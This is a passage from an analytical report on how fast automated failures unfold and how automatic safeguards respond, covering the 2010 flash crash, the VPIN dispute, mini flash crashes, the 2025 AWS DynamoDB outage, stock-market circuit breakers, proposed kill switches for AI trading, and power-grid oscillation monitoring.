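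Somebody also needs the authority to disconnect. If disconnecting by mistake would have cost Knight $2 million in lost business, it was worth doing as soon as the chance of a $460 million loss passed about 0.4%. An employee is unlikely to see it that way, because the firm will know who cost it the $2 million, while the blame for waiting is shared. A firm that wants staff to act quickly could set a written limit beyond which a named person on duty must disconnect without asking, and promise not to punish that person for false alarms. It also needs someone on duty at all times, including public holidays.

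## How much time machine-speed failures leave

Permission to stop a program is of little use without time to act on it. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop their own firm's software. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved programs from many firms, and the main futures market, already down that day, fell to its low in about four and a half minutes.

### The flash crash minute by minute

The crash began in E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators. These are the main events in New York time:

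- 1:00 p.m.: Automatic slowdowns in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange start to become much more common than usual.
- 2:30: Waiting orders to buy E-Minis are worth $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion that morning.
- 2:32: A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion.
- 2:41: The price begins to fall steeply and loses about 3% in four minutes.
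- 2:45:13: High-speed trading firms start passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they trade over 27,000, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price drops another 1.7%.
- 2:45:28: Waiting orders to buy are below 1% of their morning level. The exchange's software pauses trading.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise.
- 2:51: The fund's program finishes selling.
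- 3:00: Most individual shares are back near normal prices.

The fund's program was set to sell 9% of the volume that had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But suppose 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs then start passing the same contracts around and volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this happened after 2:41. The high-speed firms had bought some of the fund's contracts and now wanted to sell them. Their selling raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. An earlier sale by the same fund had taken more than five hours to get through its first 75,000 contracts, but this one took 20 minutes.

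The shrinking supply of buyers was visible at 2:30, 15 minutes before the low. An official would have found it hard to distinguish from a thin market on a bad day, because markets were already nervous about Greek debt and probably nobody outside the fund and its broker knew about the sale.

Watching the price would have left much less time. If the price fell steadily from 2:41, it was down 1% at about 2:42:20. An official with an alarm set at a 1% fall would have had three minutes to find out what was happening, decide to intervene and reach somebody at the exchange.

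### The five-second pause

A function called Stop Logic triggered the exchange's pause. Many traders leave *stop-loss orders*, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Those sales can lower the price enough to trigger more stop-loss orders. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), Stop Logic pauses trading when the next stop-loss orders would push the E-Mini price outside a range of 6 points either way.

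The end of the fall was far too quick for a person to stop. Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told senators that the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The last 6 points took five milliseconds, according to a CME Group letter. After the pause, the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while the price was rising. So if the pause stopped the fall, it did so without ending the sale that had started the trouble, and its designers did not need to know about that sale. The regulators' staffs thought the pause gave traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset. This is good evidence for automatic pauses, but it is one event, and the price might have started rising anyway once it was low enough to attract buyers.

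The pause covered only futures. At about 2:45, many firms' share-trading programs also stopped, as their owners had designed them to do after sudden price moves, so that staff could check what was happening. Staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. The late price quotes that Haldane described made this harder. ForexLive (2010), citing a later official summary, reported that the late quotes affected 1,665 securities on the New York Stock Exchange for over five minutes from 2:44.

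Some firms offered worse prices, and many stopped trading. Each decision was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. According to CME Group, Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures had started to recover. Giving people time to think helped in the futures market, but in the stock market thousands of sell orders kept arriving in the meantime.

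Understanding the crash took much longer than the crash itself. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), who headed the two regulators, noted that their staffs published preliminary findings after 12 days and the full report after almost five months. The staffs had to collect and check hundreds of millions of records, which firms and exchanges had kept in different formats, before they could say who had done what.

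### The dispute over VPIN

The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara claimed that VPIN, the measure of one-sided trading that the Berkeley group tested, signalled the crash up to several hours ahead. This account of their claim comes from two critics, Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN Under Ideal Trade Classification*.

To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time, so the indicator updates faster when trading speeds up. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, but one of them usually starts it by accepting the other's waiting offer. If *B* is the volume that buyers started in a bucket, *S* is the volume that sellers started, and *V* is the size of each bucket, then over the latest *n* buckets

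VPIN = (|*B*₁ − *S*₁| + … + |*B*ₙ − *S*ₙ|) ÷ (*n* × *V*)

A bucket of 1,000 contracts with 700 sales and 300 purchases contributes 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4. In theory, dealers who keep buying from determined sellers lose money and eventually withdraw. A high VPIN is supposed to show this pressure before they do.

Trading records often don't show whether the buyer or the seller started each trade, so the later version of VPIN estimates this from price changes. If the price doesn't move, it attributes half the volume to buyers. If the price falls by one standard deviation, it attributes 16% to buyers, and if the price falls by two, about 2%. The estimated imbalances between buying and selling are then 0%, 68% and 95% of volume. VPIN therefore tends to rise whenever prices move sharply, regardless of who started the trades. Since a volatile market usually stays volatile for a while, an indicator like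 this can predict volatility without detecting one-sided trading.

Using detailed records of S&P 500 futures, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) found in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* that VPIN did not help to predict volatility once they accounted for current volume and volatility. They also found that it had not reached an unusual extreme before the flash crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that its record high came after the crash. In a further paper, they found that VPIN calculated from accurate data on who had started each trade behaved in the opposite way to the version based on price changes.

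Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara answered an early version of this criticism in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012) and published a rejoinder in 2014, but the two sides did not reach agreement. The critics seem to have the stronger case, because an indicator of one-sided trading should improve with better data about who is buying and selling.

The Berkeley tests on two shares do not settle the matter, because Bethel and colleagues did not give a false alarm rate for VPIN, and that rate could easily be too high. If trading fills 50 buckets a day and an alarm sounds whenever VPIN is in its highest 1% of readings, a trading year of 252 days would produce 126 alarming readings, though many would come in clusters. In a market that has a flash crash once in several years, there would be hundreds of alarming readings for each crash.

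If VPIN had given several hours' warning, people would have had plenty of time to act, but it would have been hard to decide whether to believe it. Andersen suggested monitoring the waiting orders directly instead, according to a summary of his talk at Imperial College London. The number of waiting orders did shrink before the flash crash, but this indicator would need the same test on quiet days.

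### Crashes shorter than a reaction

The flash crash left people minutes to react, but many smaller crashes leave them no time. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, or at least 12 per trading day across the market.

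Research has found that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. People usually take about a second to notice something and physically react.

Johnson and colleagues also thought that the market worked differently at these speeds. The sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, in which doubling the size of a move always cuts its frequency by the same factor. The fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. They interpreted these durations as the point below which only machines influence prices.

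Their explanation is that traders crowd into the same strategies. In their model, *N* traders choose among about 2^(*m*+1) meaningfully different strategies, each based on the last *m* price movements. With 100 traders and *m* = 7, there are 256 strategies, so few traders act alike. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little memory, which means a smaller *m*. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and many traders end up using the same one by accident. Quadrupling the number of traders roughly doubles the typical price swing when strategies are plentiful, but quadruples it when they are crowded. This would be an interaction failure, since every program could be working as its owner wanted.

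Later studies cast doubt on this explanation. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of these events, which can happen without feedback between machines. They also found that large orders were more common during the financial crisis. This might explain why the ten shares with the most events in Johnson and colleagues' data all belonged to financial institutions.

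Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed these crashes on the way US rules divide trading among exchanges. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a trader can use a special type of order to run quickly through several worse prices on one exchange, even if another exchange has better offers behind its best price.

The most recent evidence also points to a shortage of waiting orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among the 100 heavily traded shares they studied in each year. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares, as investors who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy. Events were most common just after the main trading session opened and just after it closed, when there are often gaps between waiting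 orders. Henrichs and colleagues think these gaps matter more than whether a person or a machine placed the order, although they do not rule out other causes.

They also found that the spread between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event. This could be an early-warning indicator, but they measured time in successive changes in the spread rather than in seconds, so the lead time is unclear. It may well be too short for anyone to read the indicator.

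The critics have a good case that most of these events are not interaction failures, but they do not dispute how short the events are. A person can't interrupt a crash that lasts half a second, whether one order or many programs caused it. Fewer than 40% of the events that Braun and colleagues studied had recovered completely within the next 100 trades.

### An empty address at Amazon

Outside finance, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began instantly in October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and three programs called Enactors put them into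 effect. The Enactors worked independently so that the system could keep running if one failed.

Late on 19 October, US Pacific time, the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new list with its old one. By then its check was out of date.
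4. The faster Enactor deleted all lists that were much older than its own. One of these was now in use, so the main address became empty.

After this, none of the Enactors could apply an update, and people had to repair the address by hand. An engineer testing any one Enactor alone might have found nothing wrong. The case is only a borderline interaction failure, though, because one company owned all the programs and calls the timing problem a defect.

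New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 p.m. AWS writes that engineers started work immediately, but doesn't say when the first alarm went off. The engineers had traced the problem to DynamoDB's addresses by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the failures began. Temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services by 1:15, and the addresses were fully restored at 2:25, two hours and 37 minutes into the outage.

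The first Enactor's delays were a measurable warning sign, but AWS does not say how long they lasted. They would have looked like a minor slowdown to anyone who did not already know how an old list could replace a new one. An engineer who knew this would have done better to make the Enactor repeat its check just before changing the address than to set an alarm on its speed.

Later stages of the outage left engineers more time to respond. An AWS system must check in with each of its rental servers every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the system slowly lost its record of which servers it was managing. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-establish them all at once, which took so long that the attempts expired and had to be queued again. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before 4:14, when they began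 limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines. The system had caught up by 5:28. If they had rehearsed the situation, they could have prepared the limits during the two and a half hours when DynamoDB was down.

The resulting backlog then disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, so the checks alternately failed and passed. Each failure took working equipment out of service. Errors began at 5:30, but the monitoring systems did not detect the problem until 6:52. At 9:36 engineers ended the errors by turning off some of the automatic protection. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity this protection can remove.

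### Build-up and cascade

The table compares the measured times. Clock times are US Pacific for AWS and New York for the market events. Response times run from the onset unless noted otherwise.

| Event | Onset | First usable signal | Worst point | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, futures | 2:32 p.m., large sale begins | Few waiting buyers by 2:30; steep fall from 2:41 | 2:45:28 p.m. | Automatic pause within a second of the final plunge |
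| Flash crash, shares | About 2:45 p.m. | Fall in futures from 2:41 | 2:47:54 p.m. for Accenture | About 15 minutes until most prices were normal |
| Sub-second price spikes | First price move | Perhaps a wider spread | Within 1.5 seconds | About a second for a person just to react |
| Knight Capital | 9:30 a.m. | Emails from 8:01 | About 10:15 a.m. | 45 minutes |
| AWS, DynamoDB addresses | 11:48 p.m. | Slow Enactor, if anyone had understood it | 11:48 p.m. | 50 minutes to diagnose, 2 hours 37 minutes to repair |
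| AWS, load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | Alarm at 6:52 | Not reported | 4 hours 6 minutes, including 82 minutes to detect |

Several of these failures built up slowly and then cascaded quickly. Before the flash crash, buyers became scarcer over several hours. Once the high-speed firms were passing contracts among themselves, there were 15 seconds left. The Iberian blackout of 2025 also ended in a cascade that took seconds. A person can watch a build-up, but in a cascade the only useful response is an automatic one, already set up to be triggered by the measurement.

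This makes the build-up more valuable than it looks, even when the signal is vague. At 2:30 an exchange official could not have known that a crash was coming, but could have asked large sellers to slow down or made the automatic pauses more sensitive for the rest of the day. Both steps cause little enough disruption to repeat on many bad afternoons when no crash follows. They would have to be prepared in advance, because the official had 15 minutes, and a committee could easily spend that long gathering its members.

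People can do more to limit harm when it continues after the cascade. The price spikes were over before anyone could help. At Amazon, nobody could have stopped the address from becoming empty, but every hour that engineers saved through faster diagnosis would have spared customers an hour of disruption.

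## Circuit breakers: halting markets without foreseeing the cause

When a cascade lasts seconds, somebody has to choose the response before it starts. US stock exchanges have done this with circuit breakers since 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day the previous October. The people who wrote the first rules weren't considering a pandemic, but later versions halted the whole market four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. Circuit breakers are therefore a good test of whether an automatic response can work against a cause its designers never considered.

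### Halts for the whole market

Under current US rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from its previous close stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

The fullest account of these rules is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms. Software checks the index once a second, so a halt can begin almost immediately, but the checks start only when the market opens at 9:30 a.m.

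The exchanges needed several attempts to find these thresholds. The 1988 rules stopped trading when the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then about 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage fall. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points, but that was only 4.54%, a fall the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. When the Dow fell that far that month, trading stopped for half an hour. The Dow hit the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day.

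The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. That was too high to halt trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that afternoon, because the first-level halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the mutual fund's program began selling at 2:32.

### A share that hits its band

After the flash crash, US regulators also approved limits for individual companies' shares. Each share has a price band around its average price over the last five minutes, and nobody can trade outside the band. The band is normally 5% either way for large companies' shares, 10% for most smaller companies' shares, and wider for very cheap shares.

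Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the last five minutes, so the band runs from $95 to $105. A huge order to sell arrives:

1. The order uses up all the offers to buy between $100 and $95.
2. The rest of the order waits at $95, because it can't trade any lower.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, trading continues.
4. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

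A price band blocks trades outside its limits before they happen, so there is no response delay. Accenture's shares fell from $40 to one cent in about three seconds in 2010. A 5% band would have blocked the first trade below $38.

The band is much less useful against a slow fall, because the average follows the price down. A share that loses 4% every five minutes stays only about 2% below its recent average, so it never reaches the edge of the band. After an hour it has lost

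1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%

without a single pause. The band also ignores most of the ultrafast crashes that Johnson and colleagues counted, since a move of 0.8% is far inside it.

### Futures, Europe and the night

Futures exchanges have their own circuit breakers. In 2010, CME's software paused trading for five seconds. Since October 2020, CME has barred traders from selling S&P 500 futures overnight at more than 7% below a reference price. A tighter limit of 3.5% moves with the market.

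European exchanges mostly rely on *volatility interruptions*. When a trade would take a share's price outside its permitted range, the exchange stops ordinary trading in that share and holds an auction, usually for a few minutes. Exchanges commonly check one range around the latest price and another around the price at the last auction. Suppose these are 3% and 8%, and a share falls by 1% every ten minutes. No single fall breaks the 3% range, but the ninth would take the share more than 8% below the auction price, so the interruption comes after an hour and a half. Each exchange sets its own ranges, and Europe has no common index whose fall would halt every exchange at once.

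| Mechanism | What it measures | How fast it acts | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 against the previous close | Index checked every second | Nights; 7% and 13% falls from 3:25 p.m. |
| US single-share band | Price against a five-minute average | Blocks trades at once; pauses after 15 seconds | Nights; slow falls |
| CME overnight limit | Futures price against a reference price | Blocks trades at once | Funds and shares that trade before the market opens |
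| European volatility interruption | Price against the latest price and an earlier auction | At once | Other exchanges that trade the same share |

The gap in overnight coverage matters more as trading hours lengthen. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, a new exchange that planned to trade US shares for 23 hours a day on weekdays once the exchanges' shared data feeds could support it. Nasdaq aimed to start trading around the clock on weekdays in the second half of 2026. The daytime rules would not stop a crash at 3 a.m. unless they were extended, and extending the market-wide halt would first require an index that is calculated overnight.

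### Four halts in March 2020

All four halts came at the 7% threshold, as fear of Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Time since the market opened | Lowest point of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 4 minutes | −8.01% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 6 minutes | −9.58% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 1 second | −12.18% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 3 hours 26 minutes | −9.83% |

The MWCB Working Group compared these days with the calm markets of January 2020 and with the other, volatile days from 24 February to 1 May. It measured, among other things, how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large before the halts, but soon after trading resumed they fell to the level of the other volatile days. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early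 halts, the opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as much trading as the opening auctions in January.

The group, which was assessing its own rules, concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The evidence that they caused no harm is stronger than the evidence that they calmed the market. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually jump around more than they do later, so prices might have settled without a halt. There were also no comparable days without a halt, because every 7% fall triggers one. The closest is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% at its lowest and trading continued.

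The halts were only partly automatic. The stock exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities by electronic message, but staff at CME had to halt the futures by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The New York Stock Exchange had started each call before the index had fallen 7%, when it saw that a halt was likely. Without that early warning, the futures would presumably have traded for longer.

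The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reached a similarly favourable view after studying detailed trading data from the same four days. On average, returns stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Its researchers also compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference, so being in the index didn't matter much. Because trading stopped in both groups, any conclusion about the effect of the halts still depends on comparing the market before and after them. The researchers also found that dealers were more reluctant to offer prices after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one share.

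### Who buys while the price falls

The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* (2017) examined a sample of sharp price falls that had triggered halts on the London Stock Exchange, and concluded that the halts broadly helped to cool the market. Large investment banks sold heavily during the falls and seemed to contribute most to them. High-speed firms bought, which may have slowed the falls, but their support was limited because by shortly before the halt they had sold almost exactly as much as they had bought.

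When London halted trading in a share, European law allowed traders to continue elsewhere, but very few did. This is reassuring if the fear is that a halt on one exchange simply moves the selling to another. But traders may have waited because the London auction set the price that everyone else used, and they might not wait if another exchange were just as important.

The US experience in 2020 was less reassuring. Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures hit their overnight limit, then 5%. The largest fund that tracks the index kept trading, and on 16 March its highest and lowest prices before the opening were almost 10% apart. That suggests people kept selling the fund after the futures could fall no further.

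### The magnet effect

A halt can also cause the selling that it is meant to stop. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of this *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins. Someone who wants to sell today should do so immediately if

chance of a halt > cost of selling now ÷ cost of being unable to sell

Suppose selling quickly costs a fund 0.4% of the value of its shares. If a halt would last until tomorrow and cost the fund 4%, the fund should sell as soon as the chance of a halt passes 10%. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost 0.5%, the fund should wait until the chance passes 80%. Each early sale pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives the next fund more reason to sell, so the circuit breaker itself creates an interaction failure.

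China seems to have had this problem in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the breaker closed the market after about a quarter of an hour of trading. The authorities suspended the breaker from the next day.

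After the first pause in China, a further fall of two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. In the US, the first and second thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt is also short. Still, the Chinese case is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, and many expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week.

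In 2016 the Chinese evidence led an SEC advisory committee to suggest raising the first US threshold from 7% back to 10%. The MWCB Working Group disagreed, pointing out that prices in March 2020 did not stop at a threshold or fall rapidly to the next one. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%.

These examples are weak evidence of whether traders rush to sell before a halt. On 16 March the index fell 7% within a second of the opening, so nobody had time to rush. Its later slide began in the last 35 minutes of the day, when a 13% fall could no longer trigger a halt, so traders had no reason to rush. The 18 March halt was the only one of the four that traders had hours to anticipate. More direct evidence comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, whose researchers found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just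 before the halts.

This evidence suggests that short halts with widely spaced thresholds don't attract much selling. Nobody knows whether the same is true of the 20% threshold, which closes the US market for the day, because the index has not fallen that far in a day since the exchanges adopted the current rules in 2012.

### When halts hide the price

On 24 August 2015, the trouble came from too many small halts. US shares opened sharply lower after Asian markets fell overnight. The S&P 500 never fell by the 7% needed to halt the whole market, but price bands paused trading in individual shares and funds. SEC staff counted 1,278 of these pauses across 471 securities.

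Most of the pauses were in *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. A dealer normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of what it holds by buying one and selling the other. Suppose a fund holds 100 shares in equal amounts, and trading in 20 of them has stopped. If those 20 could reopen anywhere from unchanged to 20% lower, the dealer doesn't know the fund's value to within

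20% × 20% = 4%

A dealer who usually earns a few hundredths of a percent on each trade will offer a much lower price or stop trading. That morning the prices of some funds fell by a fifth or more while the shares they held fell far less. The falls then triggered trading pauses in the funds too, so dealers could not use the funds' prices to judge what the shares were worth.

The exchanges have since improved how they restart trading. One method is a *collar*, a price range for the reopening auction that widens in steps if there are too few buyers. In March 2020, funds on exchanges that used such collars were less likely to pause again soon after reopening than funds on Nasdaq, which didn't yet have them. The funds also differed in other ways, so the collars may not explain the whole difference.

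### A market that stops working before the price falls

Giovanni Cespa and Thierry Foucault's *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes* (2014) explains why losing the price of one asset can damage trading in another. Dealers in one asset learn from the prices of others, as when a dealer in an oil company's shares watches the price of oil. If oil becomes *illiquid*, meaning that even a small trade moves its price a long way, its price becomes a less reliable guide. The share dealer is then less certain what the shares are worth and takes less risk, so the shares become illiquid too. Oil dealers who watch the shares then have the same problem, which makes oil even more illiquid.

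A simplified version shows how this can grow. Suppose a shock of size *s* makes asset A less liquid, and a fraction *b* of any loss of liquidity in one asset passes to the other. The total losses are

loss in A = *s* ÷ (1 − *b*²)

loss in B = *b* × *s* ÷ (1 − *b*²)

If *b* is 0.5, A loses 1.3 times the original shock and B 0.7 times. If *b* is 0.9, A loses 5.3 times the shock and B 4.7 times. In Cespa and Foucault's fuller model, the same conditions can also produce either a liquid or an illiquid market, so a small shock can tip the market from one to the other.

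Dealers can withdraw while the last recorded price still looks normal, and a breaker that measures only the price will not react until somebody tries to sell. On the day of the flash crash, the total value of waiting orders to buy S&P 500 futures had fallen by more than half by 2:30 p.m., well before the steepest drop in price.

An exchange could set a breaker to trigger when waiting orders run low. But traders can cancel waiting orders for free, so someone who wanted a halt could easily cause one. A halt would also remove a price that dealers in other assets were watching, which could spread the problem to those assets. Slowing large sellers seems a better response to thin trading than stopping everyone.

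### A breaker for AI trading

The Bank of England has raised the possibility of a market-wide mechanism to halt AI trading, but the idea is at a very early stage. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that the Bank's simulation work "can also explore" whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She gave no trigger, threshold or date. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the measures more firmly, as "under consideration". In September, Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had called for a kill switch, which could equally mean one for individual AI systems or one for a market.

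Read literally, Breeden's phrase "faulty AI models" would exclude interaction failures, which can happen when no individual model is faulty. A switch that required evidence of a fault might never be triggered in such cases.

Existing price triggers cover AI agents that trade shares on exchanges, because a 7% fall halts trading whatever caused it. To add anything, a new breaker would have to measure something else, cover other markets or stop only the AI agents.

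Stopping only the agents could easily make a crash worse. Suppose there are orders to sell 100 shares and buy 80. If agents placed orders to sell 60 and buy 32, removing them leaves 40 to sell and 48 to buy, and the price should stop falling. But if agents placed orders to sell 30 and buy 48, removing them leaves 70 to sell and only 32 to buy. The FCA found something closer to this second case in London, where the fast programs were buying and the big banks were selling. Nobody knows yet which side AI agents will be on, although Jakubowski reports Hall's warning that they could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

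A selective switch also needs a way to identify the agents' orders. The Financial Policy Committee's November assessment covers agents that act for consumers, and Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Regulators would need much the same records for trading agents, and need them instantly. When a person approves an AI's recommendation, it is not obvious whether the order counts as the agent's or the person's.

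### What the designers have to foresee

Circuit breakers can work even when nobody foresaw the cause. A price band would have stopped Accenture's shares from trading at one cent whether the selling came from a fund's program, a typing error or a group of AI agents.

Designers of circuit breakers still have to foresee where the trouble will appear. The market-wide halt was not triggered in the flash crash because the threshold was too high and the rule had stopped applying two minutes before the sale began. In 2015 the index stayed above the level that would have triggered a halt while the prices of individual funds collapsed. Designers also have to guess where people will trade when one market stops. An overnight limit on futures is not much use if everyone can sell a fund instead.

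Circuit breakers also rely on an assumption about why people are selling, even if not about what started it. A pause helps when people are panicking or when programs are reacting to one another's trades. It wouldn't have helped the British pension funds in 2022, which needed cash to meet demands from their lenders. If the gilt market had closed, the demands would still have been due, and the funds couldn't have sold gilts to meet them.

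Planning for a halt can reveal faults in the circuit breaker itself. In 2019 the US exchanges prepared to rehearse what would happen after a 20% fall, which had not occurred since circuit breakers began in 1988. The rehearsal didn't require them to assume a cause for the fall. They discovered that they had different plans for opening the next morning, and that one of the shared data feeds would have rejected some of the day's closing prices. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four halts.

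## Power grids: wide-area monitoring and automatic protection

A power grid can't pause the way a stock exchange can, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. When something goes wrong, automatic equipment disconnects part of the grid to save the rest. Grid operators also have faster and more precise sensors than any financial regulator, so grids are a good example of what live monitoring and automatic protection can do when the engineering is mature.

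### How operators read a swing

A *phasor measurement unit* (PMU) is a grid sensor that records voltage and current many times a second and stamps each reading with a precise time, using the same time reference as other PMUs. The voltage on a European grid rises and falls 50 times a second. Each reading gives the size of this wave and its angle, which is how far through its cycle the wave was at that instant.

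Angles from two places are comparable only if the clocks agree. A cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond would shift the angle by

360° × (1 ÷ 20) = 18°

which could easily be larger than the real difference. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes how PMUs take their time from GPS signals and how central computers line up readings from distant substations in real time.

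The difference in angle between two places determines how much power flows between them. After a disturbance, the generators in one region can speed up and slow down against those in another, and the angles and power flows swing with them. In continental Europe, the best-known swing of this kind repeats about every five seconds (0.2 Hz) and is usually large in Spain and Portugal. A PMU that takes 50 readings a second records about 250 in each swing.

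Operators also want to know how quickly a swing dies away. If the *damping ratio* is ζ, then for small values each peak is roughly this fraction of the one before:

e^(−2πζ)

With a damping ratio of 5%, each peak is about 73% as high as the last, and a 0.2 Hz swing halves in 11 seconds. With a ratio of 1%, each peak is 94% as high as the last, and halving takes 55 seconds. If the ratio is negative, the swing grows until something disconnects. Many operators try to keep the ratio above 5%, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US non-profit research institute for the power industry.

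Software can estimate the damping ratio, ζ, by fitting decaying waves to a visible swing or by analyzing the small random movements that are always present. The second method resembles looking for critical slowing down, since a swing's recovery rate is 2π × frequency × ζ, which falls to zero as the damping disappears.

A low damping estimate can mean that the grid is poorly damped, or that a faulty controller at one power plant is pushing the grid in a steady rhythm. In the second case, called a *forced oscillation*, the swing continues because the plant keeps driving it, so the best remedy is to find the plant. EPRI notes that extra frequencies, such as 0.4 and 0.6 Hz alongside 0.2 Hz, can indicate a forced oscillation.

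Operators already act on this monitoring. *Operational experience with synchrophasor-based oscillation monitoring at RTE France* describes a live system at RTE, the French grid operator, that tracks poorly damped swings and alerts operators, who then adjust the flow of power between France and Spain. Adjusting the flow helps because it changes the damping, which in RTE's simulations (slides from NASPI, 2020) was about 17% when France sent 2,800 MW to Spain but less than 6% when Spain sent the same amount to France. According to the slides, the real grid is less regular, and damping can be low even when power flows towards Spain.

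### Protection from a list and protection from a measurement

A *protection scheme* is equipment that automatically disconnects lines, generators or customers to save the rest of a power grid. Some schemes respond to specific events listed in advance. Suppose two lines each carry 1,000 MW away from a group of hydroelectric plants, and each can safely carry 1,400 MW. If one line fails, the other would have to carry 2,000 MW. Engineers who have simulated this failure can connect the first line's switches to the plants so that 600 MW of generation disconnects as soon as the line does.

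The scheme can act within a fraction of a second because it doesn't have to wait for an overload. But it still depends on stress scenarios, since its response is set in advance for trouble on a list of lines, and it does nothing if the trouble starts on any other line.

Other schemes respond to a measured quantity, whatever changed it. The most common is *low-frequency demand disconnection*, also known as load shedding. When generators produce less than customers use, they slow down and the frequency falls. In an isolated grid it initially falls at about

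(shortfall ÷ rated power of the generators) × 50 ÷ (2 × *H*) Hz per second

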